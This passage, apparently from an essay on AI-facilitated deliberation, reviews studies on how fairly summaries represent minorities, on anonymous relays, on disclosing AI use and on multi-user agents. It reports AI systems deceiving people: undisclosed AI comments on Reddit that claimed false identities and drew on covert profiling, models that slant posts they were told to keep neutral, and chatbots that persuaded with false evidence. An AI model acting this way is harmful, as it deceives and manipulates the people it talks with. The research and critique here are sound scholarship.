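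The diversity score looks only at minority clusters. A cluster counts as a minority if it is smaller than the median cluster, or if participants or facilitators flag it as under-represented. Each gets a salience weight, sₖ, which combines its rarity, how distinctive its topic is, and how important participants say it is:

diversity = Σ (sₖ × mₖ) / Σ sₖ

In the example, only the wheelchair cluster is below the median size of 30, so diversity is 0.3. If some residents also flag the grants cluster, and the salience weights are 0.8 for wheelchair access and 0.4 for grants, diversity rises to 0.47. Flagging a well-represented group can therefore raise the score without any change to the draft.

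Erasure works on individual critiques that someone has marked as salient. For each critique x, it multiplies the salience by how far the best match falls short of 1, and then adds up the results:

erasure = Σ sₓ × (1 − mₓ)

If one resident objects that the plans have no lift, and the objection has a salience of 0.9 and a best match of 0.3, the omission adds 0.63 to erasure. A clause about the lift that raised the match to 0.9 would cut this to 0.09. Erasure is a total, so it tends to grow with the number of critiques and is more useful for comparing drafts within one consultation than for comparing consultations.

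All three scores depend on text similarity, which can mislead. The cluster of 60 could score 0.9 because the draft repeats what one resident said and leaves out the other 59. Similarity can also miss a reversal of someone's position. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* gives an example from a toy debate about spending more on doughnuts. Swapping the positions of a supporter and an opponent lowered a standard similarity score only from 0.79 to 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scored even lower, at 0.62.

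The researchers had a second LLM read only the summary and reconstruct what each speaker had said, then compared each reconstruction with the original speech. With this method, swapping the positions lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.50. The accurate paraphrase still scored only 0.56, so a low score doesn't prove that a summary is wrong. If a recap names its speakers, the committee could use the same method without the score. It could ask an LLM that had seen only the recap what Ruth thinks, and let Ruth judge the answer.

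### Whose views go missing

The largest of these tests of public opinion summaries supports the worry about minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 4,500 other people rate LLM summaries of them. It used the ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. The model then scored summaries by 18 LLMs.

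To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every LLM represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps don't come simply from comparing a small group with a large one.

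The two ways of finding a minority picked out mostly different people, with fewer than one in ten of those in either group appearing in both. For example, one participant wrote that more data on tariffs was needed and felt alone in this fairly common view. Another linked tariffs to conversations about race and did not realise how unusual that was. A system that looks for minorities only by comparing texts would therefore miss many people who feel unheard, which is a good reason to let participants flag a cluster themselves.

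The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, although general-purpose LLMs did worse. Self-described minorities tended to write less clearly or confidently, and the model may have given vague opinions low scores regardless of the summary's content. In the same study, giving an LLM more than about 100 opinions did not improve its summaries.

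An LLM that correctly identifies which side people take may still misidentify their reasons. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon et al., 2026) gave four LLMs 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. On a sample of 150 comments, the models identified support or opposition correctly 93% to 96% of the time. But they sorted the arguments very differently. The average number of themes ranged from 137 for one model to 237 for another. On average, two models' lists of themes had only 3% of their labels in common, compared with 13% when the same model got a reworded prompt. Some of the mismatch is in wording, since one model may write "cost" where another writes "expense".

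When the models had to choose from 17 categories written by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed these disagreements without resolving them. They suggest keeping each model's reading and directing people to the comments where the models differ. In a trial with 40 comments, a human reader who saw the models' labels often came up with a reading that none of the models had produced. There was only one such reader, but the result suggests that choosing between several AI summaries is a poor substitute for letting Ruth write her own correction.

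Asking an LLM to be fair may not help much. In the parliamentary study, telling the models to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on the bias against people who spoke mid-debate. Differences between parties came mainly from omissions rather than false statements, so a fact-checker could approve every sentence and miss the problem. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) also found some evidence of differences by race and gender. It tested three small models on life-story interviews, and one preserved the meaning of Black men's accounts less well than everyone else's. Life stories are very different from consultation responses, though, and larger models might do better.

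### From challenge to ratification

Under Zaghouani's procedure, Ruth could flag any clause that misrepresents her. She would submit the clause, her original message and an explanation of up to 100 words. The system would offer two or three alternative wordings, and she should have an answer within four hours. If the dispute continued, it would go to a human facilitator. The system would log each challenge and how it ended.

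Each participant gets three challenges per round, so that nobody can flood the system. Members of under-represented clusters get more:

challenges = 3 + 2 × (1 − pₖ)

Here pₖ is the cluster's share of the representation. If that means its share of participants, each of the ten residents who want wheelchair access gets 4.8 challenges, rounded down to four. If everyone else has three, the ten hold 40 of the 310 challenges, or 13%, compared with 10% under equal limits. The extra allowance makes little difference, and making sure that these residents know about the procedure and have time to use it would help more.

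In the worked example, a cluster of 12 among the 200 participants in a transport consultation wants better disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which are their main point. One of them challenges the clause and picks one of three new wordings, and the system updates the statement without a facilitator. This is quick, but it lets one person choose the words for everyone. Another member of the cluster might dislike the new wording, as might people outside it who must also endorse the statement. At a minimum, the system should show the change to the whole group before a vote.

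Participants can also force a reconsideration if enough of them object. The suggested threshold is 20% of active participants. In the community centre committee, one member would be enough. Among the 100 residents, the ten who want wheelchair access would need ten others to join them, and the 12 in the transport example would need 28. Minorities too small to reach the threshold have to rely on individual challenges.

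Facilitators can veto any output if they record their reasons. A veto might stop a misleading draft, but it also gives power to whoever employs the facilitator. Some of the authorities in Parry's interviews tried to change citizens' final reports, and a council could do the same through its facilitator's veto, though the recorded reasons would at least leave evidence.

The last step is ratification, an explicit vote to adopt or reject the statement. Zaghouani recommends that a random subset of participants review the draft first. After revisions, the whole group votes, and the result counts only if enough people take part. Ratification may help make a judgement the group's own, but it can't replace challenges, because the 90 residents who don't mention wheelchair access could easily ratify a statement that leaves it out. The committee could attach a short note of dissent to the statement,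 so that the views of members who lose the vote stay on record.

Corrections are probably easiest while people still remember what they meant. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a consultation specialist's blog post, describes a Dutch tool called Dembrane. Participants scan a QR code, talk in small groups and record the conversation on their phones. The software transcribes the recordings and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can check, challenge and refine its interpretation. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, but that figure doesn't show how often people correct the AI or whether their corrections appear in the final report. People who hesitate to contradict the group may also hesitate to contradict the AI's summary in front of everyone. The blog post also points out that better analysis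 doesn't make an unrepresentative group representative.

### Dissent without a name

Provenance can be dangerous for a member who is afraid to disagree openly. Suppose Margaret were Tomasz's boss. He could lose a promotion if a record traced an objection back to him, so he might prefer to say nothing.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a system that hides which group member raised a view. A member sends the AI a private message, and the AI paraphrases it and posts it to the group as its own view. They expected this to increase psychological safety, people's sense that they can speak up without being punished for it.

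*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested the idea with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups worked on tasks such as deciding whom to promote. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe choice and juniors a riskier one. Juniors also believed that the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus, but everyone received the same pay.

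Each group did one task without AI and another with GPT-4o. In some groups, GPT-4o only wrote counterarguments of its own. In others, it could also relay the junior's private messages, and the seniors did not know this. It mixed the relayed objections with its own because relaying messages alone would have revealed that somebody disagreed.

| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
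|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors felt less safe when the AI relayed their views than when they had no AI, while seniors' ratings of their own safety hardly changed. Interviews suggest that juniors felt less safe because they watched the group dismiss their ideas and could not defend them as their own. Several had hoped that their ideas would carry more weight coming from the AI, but some seniors dismissed its messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors also complained that the AI made their ideas sound too formal, and that they had to wait for its next turn, which came only once every eight messages.

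The paper offers weak evidence for its abstract's claim that the relay increased juniors' participation. Juniors sent about as many messages as before and typed an average of 709 characters, compared with 578 without AI. None of the differences in message or character counts was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The drop in psychological safety is clearer, but only about a dozen juniors used the relay, and the seniors were strangers playing their bosses for 20 minutes. The researchers didn't check how powerful the seniors seemed to the juniors. An employee who could lose a real job might value the relay much more.

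Counterarguments that the AI wrote itself seem to have worked better. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied 48 people in 12 groups and found that these counterarguments made both seniors and juniors more satisfied, especially juniors. The set-up matches the larger experiment so closely that the 48 people may be among the 96, so the two results shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Like the devil's advocate in the hiring task, GPT-4o also can't supply a fact that only the junior knows.

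Hiding the source also makes a bad paraphrase hard to contest. Suppose Tomasz wrote that the library would cost half as much, and the AI tells the group that it "may merit consideration". He can't object publicly without revealing that he was the source. A relay should therefore show him the wording before posting it and let him edit or withdraw the message. He should also be able to challenge the final statement privately.

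### What the log should hold and who may read it

Zaghouani's log would store each contribution's full text with a time, a round number and a code in place of the writer's name. It would also keep the cluster maps, the candidate statements with their sources, the records of human review and the final text. Since different models can sort the same comments differently, the log should also record which model and instructions produced each draft. To support contestation, it also needs to record every challenge, the answer and the reason for any refusal.

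The log would also tag contributions with emotions and could label the writer's stance, but these entries are harder to justify. Labelling Colin as angry does little to explain why a clause appears in the statement, and he might reasonably object to the council keeping that label. Zaghouani warns that someone could reuse the system to monitor people's opinions, and recommends reducing the stored data once the deliberation is over. The council would have to keep the log at least until the deadline for challenges.

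Different people need to see different parts of the log. Every member should be able to trace their own messages and see how much support each clause has. A human reviewer handling Ruth's challenge needs her message and the disputed clause, but not Tomasz's private messages. An independent auditor may need the whole log, under a duty of confidentiality. The council needs the statement and a record that the process followed the rules. It has no obvious need to know who objected, and an employer running the same process would have even less justification for finding out. Zaghouani suggests that participants consent separately to different levels of visibility, but that consent means little if a boss can ask why someone refused.

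Replacing names with codes won't protect people in a small group. The others would know that a message about keeping a community centre's books came from Ruth. Differential privacy, which Zaghouani recommends for totals, adds random noise so that nobody can work out one person's answer from the published numbers. The totals stay useful with thousands of participants, but in a group of five, enough noise to hide Tomasz's answer would probably make them meaningless.

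The system could still confirm that an objection came from a member without naming the member. It could give Tomasz a random receipt number for his message and list that number beside any clause that drew on the message. He could then check that the statement included his point, while the others would see only that the clause had a source. Or a trusted person outside the group could inspect the log and certify that a relayed objection came from a real member. Seniors in the experiment discounted the AI's messages partly because no person seemed to be behind them, so a certificate might make them take an objection more seriously, though the experiment didn't test this.

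Both methods could reveal who disagrees. Margaret can see from the label "a member raised this" that someone disagrees, and in a group of five she may soon guess who. She could also ask everyone to show their receipts. Tomasz should therefore be able to choose, for each message, whether the AI posts it under his name, as an unnamed member's view or not at all, and the system should warn him that leaving out his name may not hide his identity.

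## What participants are told about the AI

Before Tomasz sends the AI facilitator a private message, he needs to know who can read it, what the AI will do with it and who wrote the AI's instructions. These are all part of disclosure, which is whatever participants are told about the AI. An organiser can easily disclose one of these and leave out the rest.

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI agent that used an account called SU Sleuth to comment on YouTube videos. The profile described the agent as an AI that checks facts and tries to start constructive debates, but "SU" secretly stood for Stanford University. Viewers could therefore learn that they were arguing with an AI, but not who ran it.

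### Seven layers of disclosure

The council could tell the committee at least seven things about its AI facilitator, and each is useful for something different.

| Layer | What the council might say | What a member can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | "The facilitator is a language model, not a member of staff." | Stop assuming that personal experience lies behind its messages |
| Its role | "It summarises, invites people to speak and raises counterpoints." | Object if it starts proposing budgets |
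| Its instructions | The full text | Check whether it has orders to push for agreement, and ask for changes |
| Who configured it | "The council wrote the instructions, and a company built the system." | Consider their interests and complain to the right one |
| The model | Its name and version | Look up independent tests and ask about any change of model |
| What it records | "It stores private messages until the deadline for challenges." | Decide what to write and where |
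| Known biases | "Its recaps often miss points from the middle of long threads." | Check the recaps that are most likely to be wrong |

Participants can learn less from an AI's instructions than they might expect. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes tests of a feature on X that uses the LLM Grok to explain posts. Researchers recreated the feature and found that Grok was more supportive of pro-life posts than of pro-choice ones. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to the instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". Few people would have predicted this effect from reading it. Publishing instructions therefore helps people who can run tests more than it helps Colin or Ruth directly.

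The same researchers asked LLMs from several companies to improve people's posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. The models changed the posts' positions anyway, often in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against the death penalty. If the council publishes an instruction to stay neutral, the committee will know what the model was asked to do, but only testing can show whether it complies. Knowing the model's name may not help much either if competing models have the same slant.

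### A bot called Alex

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first two layers by giving the same bot different labels. The bot, ArgumentBot, raises arguments that a group has missed.

Researchers first asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society across Europe about the use of AI in healthcare. Two of the researchers turned the answers into a list of arguments with short explanations. Groups of four or five people then had ten minutes to discuss whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the chat with the list and randomly picked an argument the group had not raised. The bot posted it as a question, such as "Have you considered reliability?", followed by the prepared explanation.

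The first study had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611, all recruited in the UK. In both studies, some groups had no bot. In other groups, the bot appeared either as "Alex", like any other participant, or as "Alex (Moderator)". The second study added two labels that identified the bot as an AI.

| Label | Distinct arguments per group, first study | Distinct arguments per group, second study | Effect on perceived representativeness, second study |
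|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 | – |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 | −0.07 SD |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 | −0.19 SD |
| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 16.4 | −0.15 SD |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 16.6 | −0.19 SD |

Groups whose bot was labeled a moderator raised about 8% to 13% more distinct arguments than groups with no bot. The effect was less consistent when the bot was labeled a participant. In the second study, neither participant label significantly increased the number of arguments individual members made.

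The count left out the bot's own messages but included people's replies to them. The bot introduced up to three arguments per discussion, and groups gained between 0.8 and 2.0 arguments, so members may just have taken up some of its suggestions. Vuk and colleagues think it may also have prompted new ideas. GPT-4o did the counting, and two of the researchers agreed with its annotations for 80% of 100 sampled comments.

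In the second study, participants with a bot gave lower ratings for representativeness, which combined how well the discussion represented their own views, how freely they could speak and whether it included marginalised groups. They also felt that people had a less equal chance to contribute. The first study found a weaker drop in representativeness and no clear change in how equal the chance to contribute seemed. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments didn't always fit the conversation and took up time in a very short discussion. The list also left out fringe opinions, so people who held them may have felt excluded.

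The paper also reports that the bot had no effect on how evenly members participated, but its main measure could hardly have detected one. The researchers divided each member's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios across conditions. Suppose the five committee members write 20 comments, an average of four each. If everyone writes four, all five ratios are 1. If Margaret writes 12 and the others write two each, the ratios are 3 for her and 0.5 for each of the others, which also average 1. The average ratio is the same however unequal the group is, apart from small differences when the researchers exclude someone. To measure evenness, they would need to compare how widely the ratios vary within each group.

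### Did the AI label matter?

ArgumentBot still increased the number of distinct arguments participants made when it was labelled as an AI moderator (0.15 SD more than with no bot, p = 0.013). But Vuk and colleagues go further and conclude that the label did not affect the results, because the differences between labelled and unlabelled bots were not statistically significant.

As in the charity experiments, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no effect. Participants with the AI moderator made 0.08 SD fewer distinct arguments than those with the moderator whose label didn't mention AI. The standard error was about 0.062, which gives this 95% confidence interval:

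−0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.062 = −0.20 to +0.04

Without the AI label, the moderator increased the number of arguments by 0.23 SD. The best estimate is that the label removed about a third of this benefit, but it might have removed most of it or added slightly to it. The published p-value for this difference is 0.57, but that seems to include a correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, it would be about 0.20.

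To show that the label makes no practical difference, researchers would have to decide how large a difference must be to matter. If they chose 0.1 SD, they would need to show that the true difference probably lies between −0.1 and +0.1 SD. The interval above is too wide for that. Even if the label had no effect, they would need more than three times as many participants per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference lies within that range.

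The AI label also seemed to lower the number of arguments by 0.08 SD when the bot was a moderator and raise it by 0.08 SD when the bot was a participant, but the difference between these effects could be due to chance. Calling the bot a moderator helped significantly when it wasn't labeled as AI, but not when it was. If the label's effect does depend on the role, one possible explanation is that people give a moderator's suggestions extra weight, but less of it when the moderator is labeled as AI.

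The experiment compared labels, and participants' beliefs may not have matched the labels they saw. A participant who saw "Alex" ask "Have you considered" three times in ten minutes might well have guessed that Alex was a bot. If many did, the experiment would underestimate how much it matters whether people know they are dealing with an AI.

### People who never join

Everyone in the ArgumentBot studies had already joined a paid discussion. But the council would have to attract volunteers, and some people might stay away if the invitation mentioned an AI facilitator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, looked for this effect in a survey of 1,850 people chosen to represent German adults.

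Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions, mapping arguments or checking facts. Three tasks were randomly assigned to AI and three to human moderators. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

People were less willing to take part when an AI did the task than when a human did (40.0% versus 47.4%), and fewer expected good quality (47.5% versus 56.9%). They were especially wary of AI for summarising and organising arguments, which is much of what AI facilitators do, but rated it about the same as humans for fact-checking. Among the 761 people who were uninterested in at least one AI-run task, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

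Willingness dropped by an average of 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of perceived AI risk increased the drop by 0.13. For people who were average in other respects, the drop would be 0.56 points if their perceived risk was two points above average and 0.04 if it was two points below. Attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference.

These results and those of the ArgumentBot studies can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The German survey compared an AI with a human, while the ArgumentBot studies compared a disclosed AI with the same AI under another label. The survey also asked people what they expected before they had tried anything, whereas ArgumentBot's participants were already in the chat, where they could judge each message and would be paid for contributing. A person might be reluctant to join an AI-facilitated discussion and still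 respond to a good argument once there.

If the council invited 1,000 residents and they acted as the German respondents said they would, about 474 would accept with a human facilitator and 400 with an AI. An experiment on those 400 might find that the discussions went well, but it would not show that 74 fewer people had agreed to take part.

People who stay away may also have different views from those who come. Suppose half of the 1,000 residents worry about AI. If 35% of the worried residents and 45% of the others accept, 400 people still come, but only 44% of them worry about AI. This could easily affect a vote on whether the council should use AI to assess benefit claims, though it might not affect one on a community centre.

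Stated interest is a rough guide to behaviour, and seeing human and AI versions side by side may have made the contrast more noticeable. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that people may warm to AI after using it, as many participants in the charity experiments seem to have done. They suggest observing whether people accept real invitations. A council could randomly offer an AI facilitator in some invitations and a human one in the others, then count who turns up. Mentioning the AI only after people had accepted would probably improve attendance, but it would take the choice away from the people who cared most about it.

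A Finnish experiment may add evidence on what happens after people join. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a trial in spring 2026 in which about 400 university students discuss the use of AI in higher education. The trial varies whether groups use AI to learn about the topic and whether they use it to bring different viewpoints together, and it measures knowledge, attitudes and trust. The abstract reports no findings. Because the trial varies how groups use AI, it will provide more evidence about the effects of AI than about the effects of disclosing it.

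### The hidden experiment on Reddit

In r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-generated comments there over about four months without telling anyone, and used deltas to measure how persuasive the comments were.

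The moderators found out when the researchers wrote to them afterwards. Their announcement to members, which appears in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists identities the AI had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another LLM had used people's posting histories to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the AI could tailor its replies to them. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

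The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they also argued the findings could help communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI. This is a serious argument, because people who planned to manipulate a forum would not announce it either. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied similar questions using a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone. That approach deceives no one, but it can't show how members would respond to an AI in a live discussion.

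How good an argument is can depend on who makes it. "I am a survivor of this, and here is what it was like" gives readers a reason to change their minds only if it happened. If an AI facilitator told the committee "my town regretted building a community centre", Ruth would be relying on an experience that nobody had. Some people feel that a good argument is equally good whoever writes it, and this may be true of a calculation that anyone can check.

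The concealment led the university to give the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit to ban the accounts and prepare legal demands. The researchers had justified the experiment by its value to the public, but Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised, decided not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the committee's decisions were not legally binding, according to a university spokesperson cited in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

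The harm to the forum is harder to measure. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can work if they don't. The university considered the risks minimal. Neither side had measured trust before and after the experiment. The damage Gilbert describes would also affect members who never read an AI comment, because they too would wonder who was real. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, notes that ethics rules centred on individual consent can miss this kind of harm to a community. It suggests that future rules may need to require community consultation and disclosure of AI authorship, and to ban false identities.

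The missing label was not solely to blame for this, because the experiment also involved false life stories, secret profiling and a broken forum rule. Vuk and colleagues, also at the University of Zurich, hid from some of their groups that Alex was an AI. But their participants had signed up for a study, and Alex claimed no personal history.

Hidden persuasion may also have less effect than people fear. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of his 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 SD, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36 SD. The hidden chatbot probably had few chances to argue, so this doesn't show that concealment itself weakens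 persuasion. An AI facilitator in the committee's chat would have them every day, because the members are there to discuss one subject.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The only general exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances. The information must be clear, and people must receive it by their first interaction.

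If the town were in the EU, a facilitator called "Alex" that looked like another resident would almost certainly break this rule. Naming it "Alex (AI Moderator)" would probably satisfy it. But the rule covers only the first layer in the table. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell Ruth who wrote the facilitator's instructions or which points its recaps tend to miss. Other laws, such as data protection law and the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, may require some further information.

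Article 50 also covers AI-generated text that an organisation publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. The organisation must disclose that an AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Suppose the AI facilitator drafts the committee's statement, the five members check it and the council takes responsibility for publishing it. The exception would then probably apply, and the townspeople might never learn that an AI wrote the first draft, although the council could still tell them in a sentence.

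California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A person who discloses the bot is not liable. A committee's internal vote is not an election, so the law probably wouldn't cover a hidden facilitator in the community centre chat. It might cover a hidden bot that deceived residents to win votes in a town referendum on the centre.

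Neither law covers an AI that discloses that it is an AI but gives a slanted account of the discussion. Sandra Wachter, a senior author on the Oxford research, says the law has not yet caught up with how AI influences opinion by drafting, editing and explaining. Until it does, an organiser who wants participants to know about such a slant must disclose more than Article 50 requires.

### Would publishing the instructions invite gaming?

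Members who know exactly how an AI facilitator works may be able to exploit it. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator was less likely to play devil's advocate when members were already arguing. If Margaret knew this, she could raise a weak objection to the centre and let Dev answer it, making the AI less likely to raise a stronger one. Colin could stay silent for ten messages so that the AI would invite him to speak just before the vote.

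Keeping the instructions secret wouldn't remove this problem, because the council and the developer would still know them, and regular users could work out some of the rules by trial and error. Publishing the instructions would at least give every member the same knowledge. Ruth could then recognise Margaret's feeble objection for what it was and ask the AI for a better one.

Some rules are also much harder to exploit than others. ArgumentBot chooses at random among the missing arguments. If 15 are missing and the members mention none of them, each has a one-in-five chance of appearing in the bot's three messages, so a member who held back an argument hoping the bot would raise it would usually be disappointed. But GPT-5 mini averaged the members' proposals in one of the charity discussions, and members could exploit that rule without reading the instructions. The council should change a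 rule like that rather than hide it.

There is a better case for temporarily withholding a few details, such as the exact score at which the facilitator speaks. The council could publish the facilitator's purpose, limits and types of intervention at the start, and the complete instructions after the vote. An independent person could hold a copy of the instructions from the start, so that members would know nobody had changed them. The council probably shouldn't use any instruction it wouldn't be willing to publish even after the vote.

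### Matching trust to performance

There is some evidence that organisers could win people's trust by wording their disclosure well. In the crowdfunding experiment in *How to Disclose?* (2026), people were less willing to back projects that relied heavily on AI. But more explicit disclosure made the creators seem more competent, which made people more willing to pledge money. This may reward honesty, but it also means that a council could improve its facilitator's reputation by rewriting the notice without changing the facilitator.

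Trust can rise for equally poor reasons when nobody discloses the use of AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that people trusted undisclosed AI-altered posts as much as human-written ones. Trust rose most when the AI was asked to add an idea, although this did not verify the content.

Knowing that a speaker is an AI also doesn't protect people from being persuaded by it. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments where participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI. The chatbots still moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. The chatbots often presented evidence, and some of it was false. These were one-to-one conversations with chatbots whose task was to persuade,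 so the figures don't apply to a neutral facilitator in a group. But they suggest that the council can't rely on a label to make people check what an AI tells them.

A more useful aim is for members to trust the AI facilitator where it does well and check it where it does badly. Suppose it writes 100 recaps over several consultations, 20 of them contain a mistake, and members have time to check 30. If the council tells members only that "AI can make mistakes", they may pick 30 at random and find about six of the mistakes. If the council has tested the system and knows that 15 of the 20 mistakes occur in the 30 recaps of long threads, it can tell members to check those, and they find 15. Members do the same amount of checking in both cases, and they don't need to trust or distrust the AI more overall.

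This kind of notice requires more work than a label, because somebody has to test the facilitator and publish unflattering results. It should be specific, since a warning that the system "may reflect biases in its training data" gives Colin little to act on, while a notice that its recaps left out one in six objections from people in the minority gives him a reason to check the recaps for his own. The council would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model or the council changed the instructions, or members might be checking for mistakes made by an earlier version.

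## Whom the AI serves and who oversees it

A committee that has read its AI facilitator's instructions still doesn't know what the facilitator will do when two people want different things from it. The developer has built general rules into the model, and the council has added its own for this committee, such as a month-end deadline for reaching a recommendation. The five members can also make requests in the chat.

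Suppose that in the second week Margaret, the chair, asks the AI facilitator to stop raising new points so that everyone can vote on Friday. Colin asks it to look for more objections to the centre. Tomasz tells it in a private message that he would rather refurbish the library and doesn't want Margaret to find out. At least one of them may feel let down by whatever the facilitator posts next.

### An assistant built for one user

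*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how developers train LLMs. The usual training format has one slot for the system's instructions and another for a single user. When several people share a chat, the software typically puts all their messages in the user's slot with names attached. Training rewards the model for satisfying a single set of preferences. Some developers also train models to put the system's instructions above users' messages, which would favour the council over all five members, but neither the format nor the training ranks Margaret's request against Colin's.

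Yang and colleagues describe an assistant with several users as choosing the action *a* that maximises a weighted sum:

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves user i, and wᵢ is that user's weight. The assistant may choose only among actions that obey certain fixed rules, for example about who may see which information. Suppose the committee's members rated three options from 0 to 10:

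| | Vote now | Hear one more objection, then vote | Discuss for another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Dev | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Colin | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Ruth | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Tomasz | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Total with equal weights | 24 | 34 | 22 |
| Total if the chair counts four times | 54 | 52 | 22 |

The committee hears another objection if everyone's wishes count equally, but votes now if the chair's count four times as much. An ordinary LLM doesn't calculate these weighted totals. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule it may favour whoever writes most assertively or most often, which would suit Margaret much better than Tomasz.

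Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in invented workplaces. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 86% to 62%, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol from 94% to 87%. The correct answer depended partly on rank, so a chief executive's order overrode an engineer's. A model that had learned to favor senior users could therefore do well on this test and still be a poor facilitator for five equals. Yang and colleagues stress that they don't recommend a fixed ranking for real use. They want authority to come from an explicit policy that people can audit, and users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

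### Loyalty to a mandate

Much of the research on AI agents assumes that an agent should be loyal to one person. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) defines loyalty as protecting that person's private information, holding to their position under pressure and refusing requests they haven't authorised. This is a good standard for an LLM that argues Colin's case while he is on holiday, but a bad one for a facilitator, because an AI loyal to Margaret in this sense would have to work against Colin.

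*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, deals mainly with an agent's duty to one person and gives less guidance when several people have conflicting claims.

The AI facilitator could instead follow a mandate that all five members accepted before the discussion began. The mandate might let any member ask for another counterpoint but require a majority to end the discussion. This difference is justified because granting Colin's request for a counterpoint takes some of Margaret's time, whereas ending the discussion at Margaret's request may leave the others to vote without hearing an argument that would have changed their minds. Margaret also supports the centre, so an early vote might help her side. Colin could abuse the rule by asking for one objection after another, so the mandate might limit each member to three requests.

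Under this mandate, the AI facilitator would post Colin's counterpoint and then ask the group whether it wanted to vote on Friday. The mandate should also rule out any instruction from a member, the council or the developer to favour a particular result.

### Private messages in a shared chat

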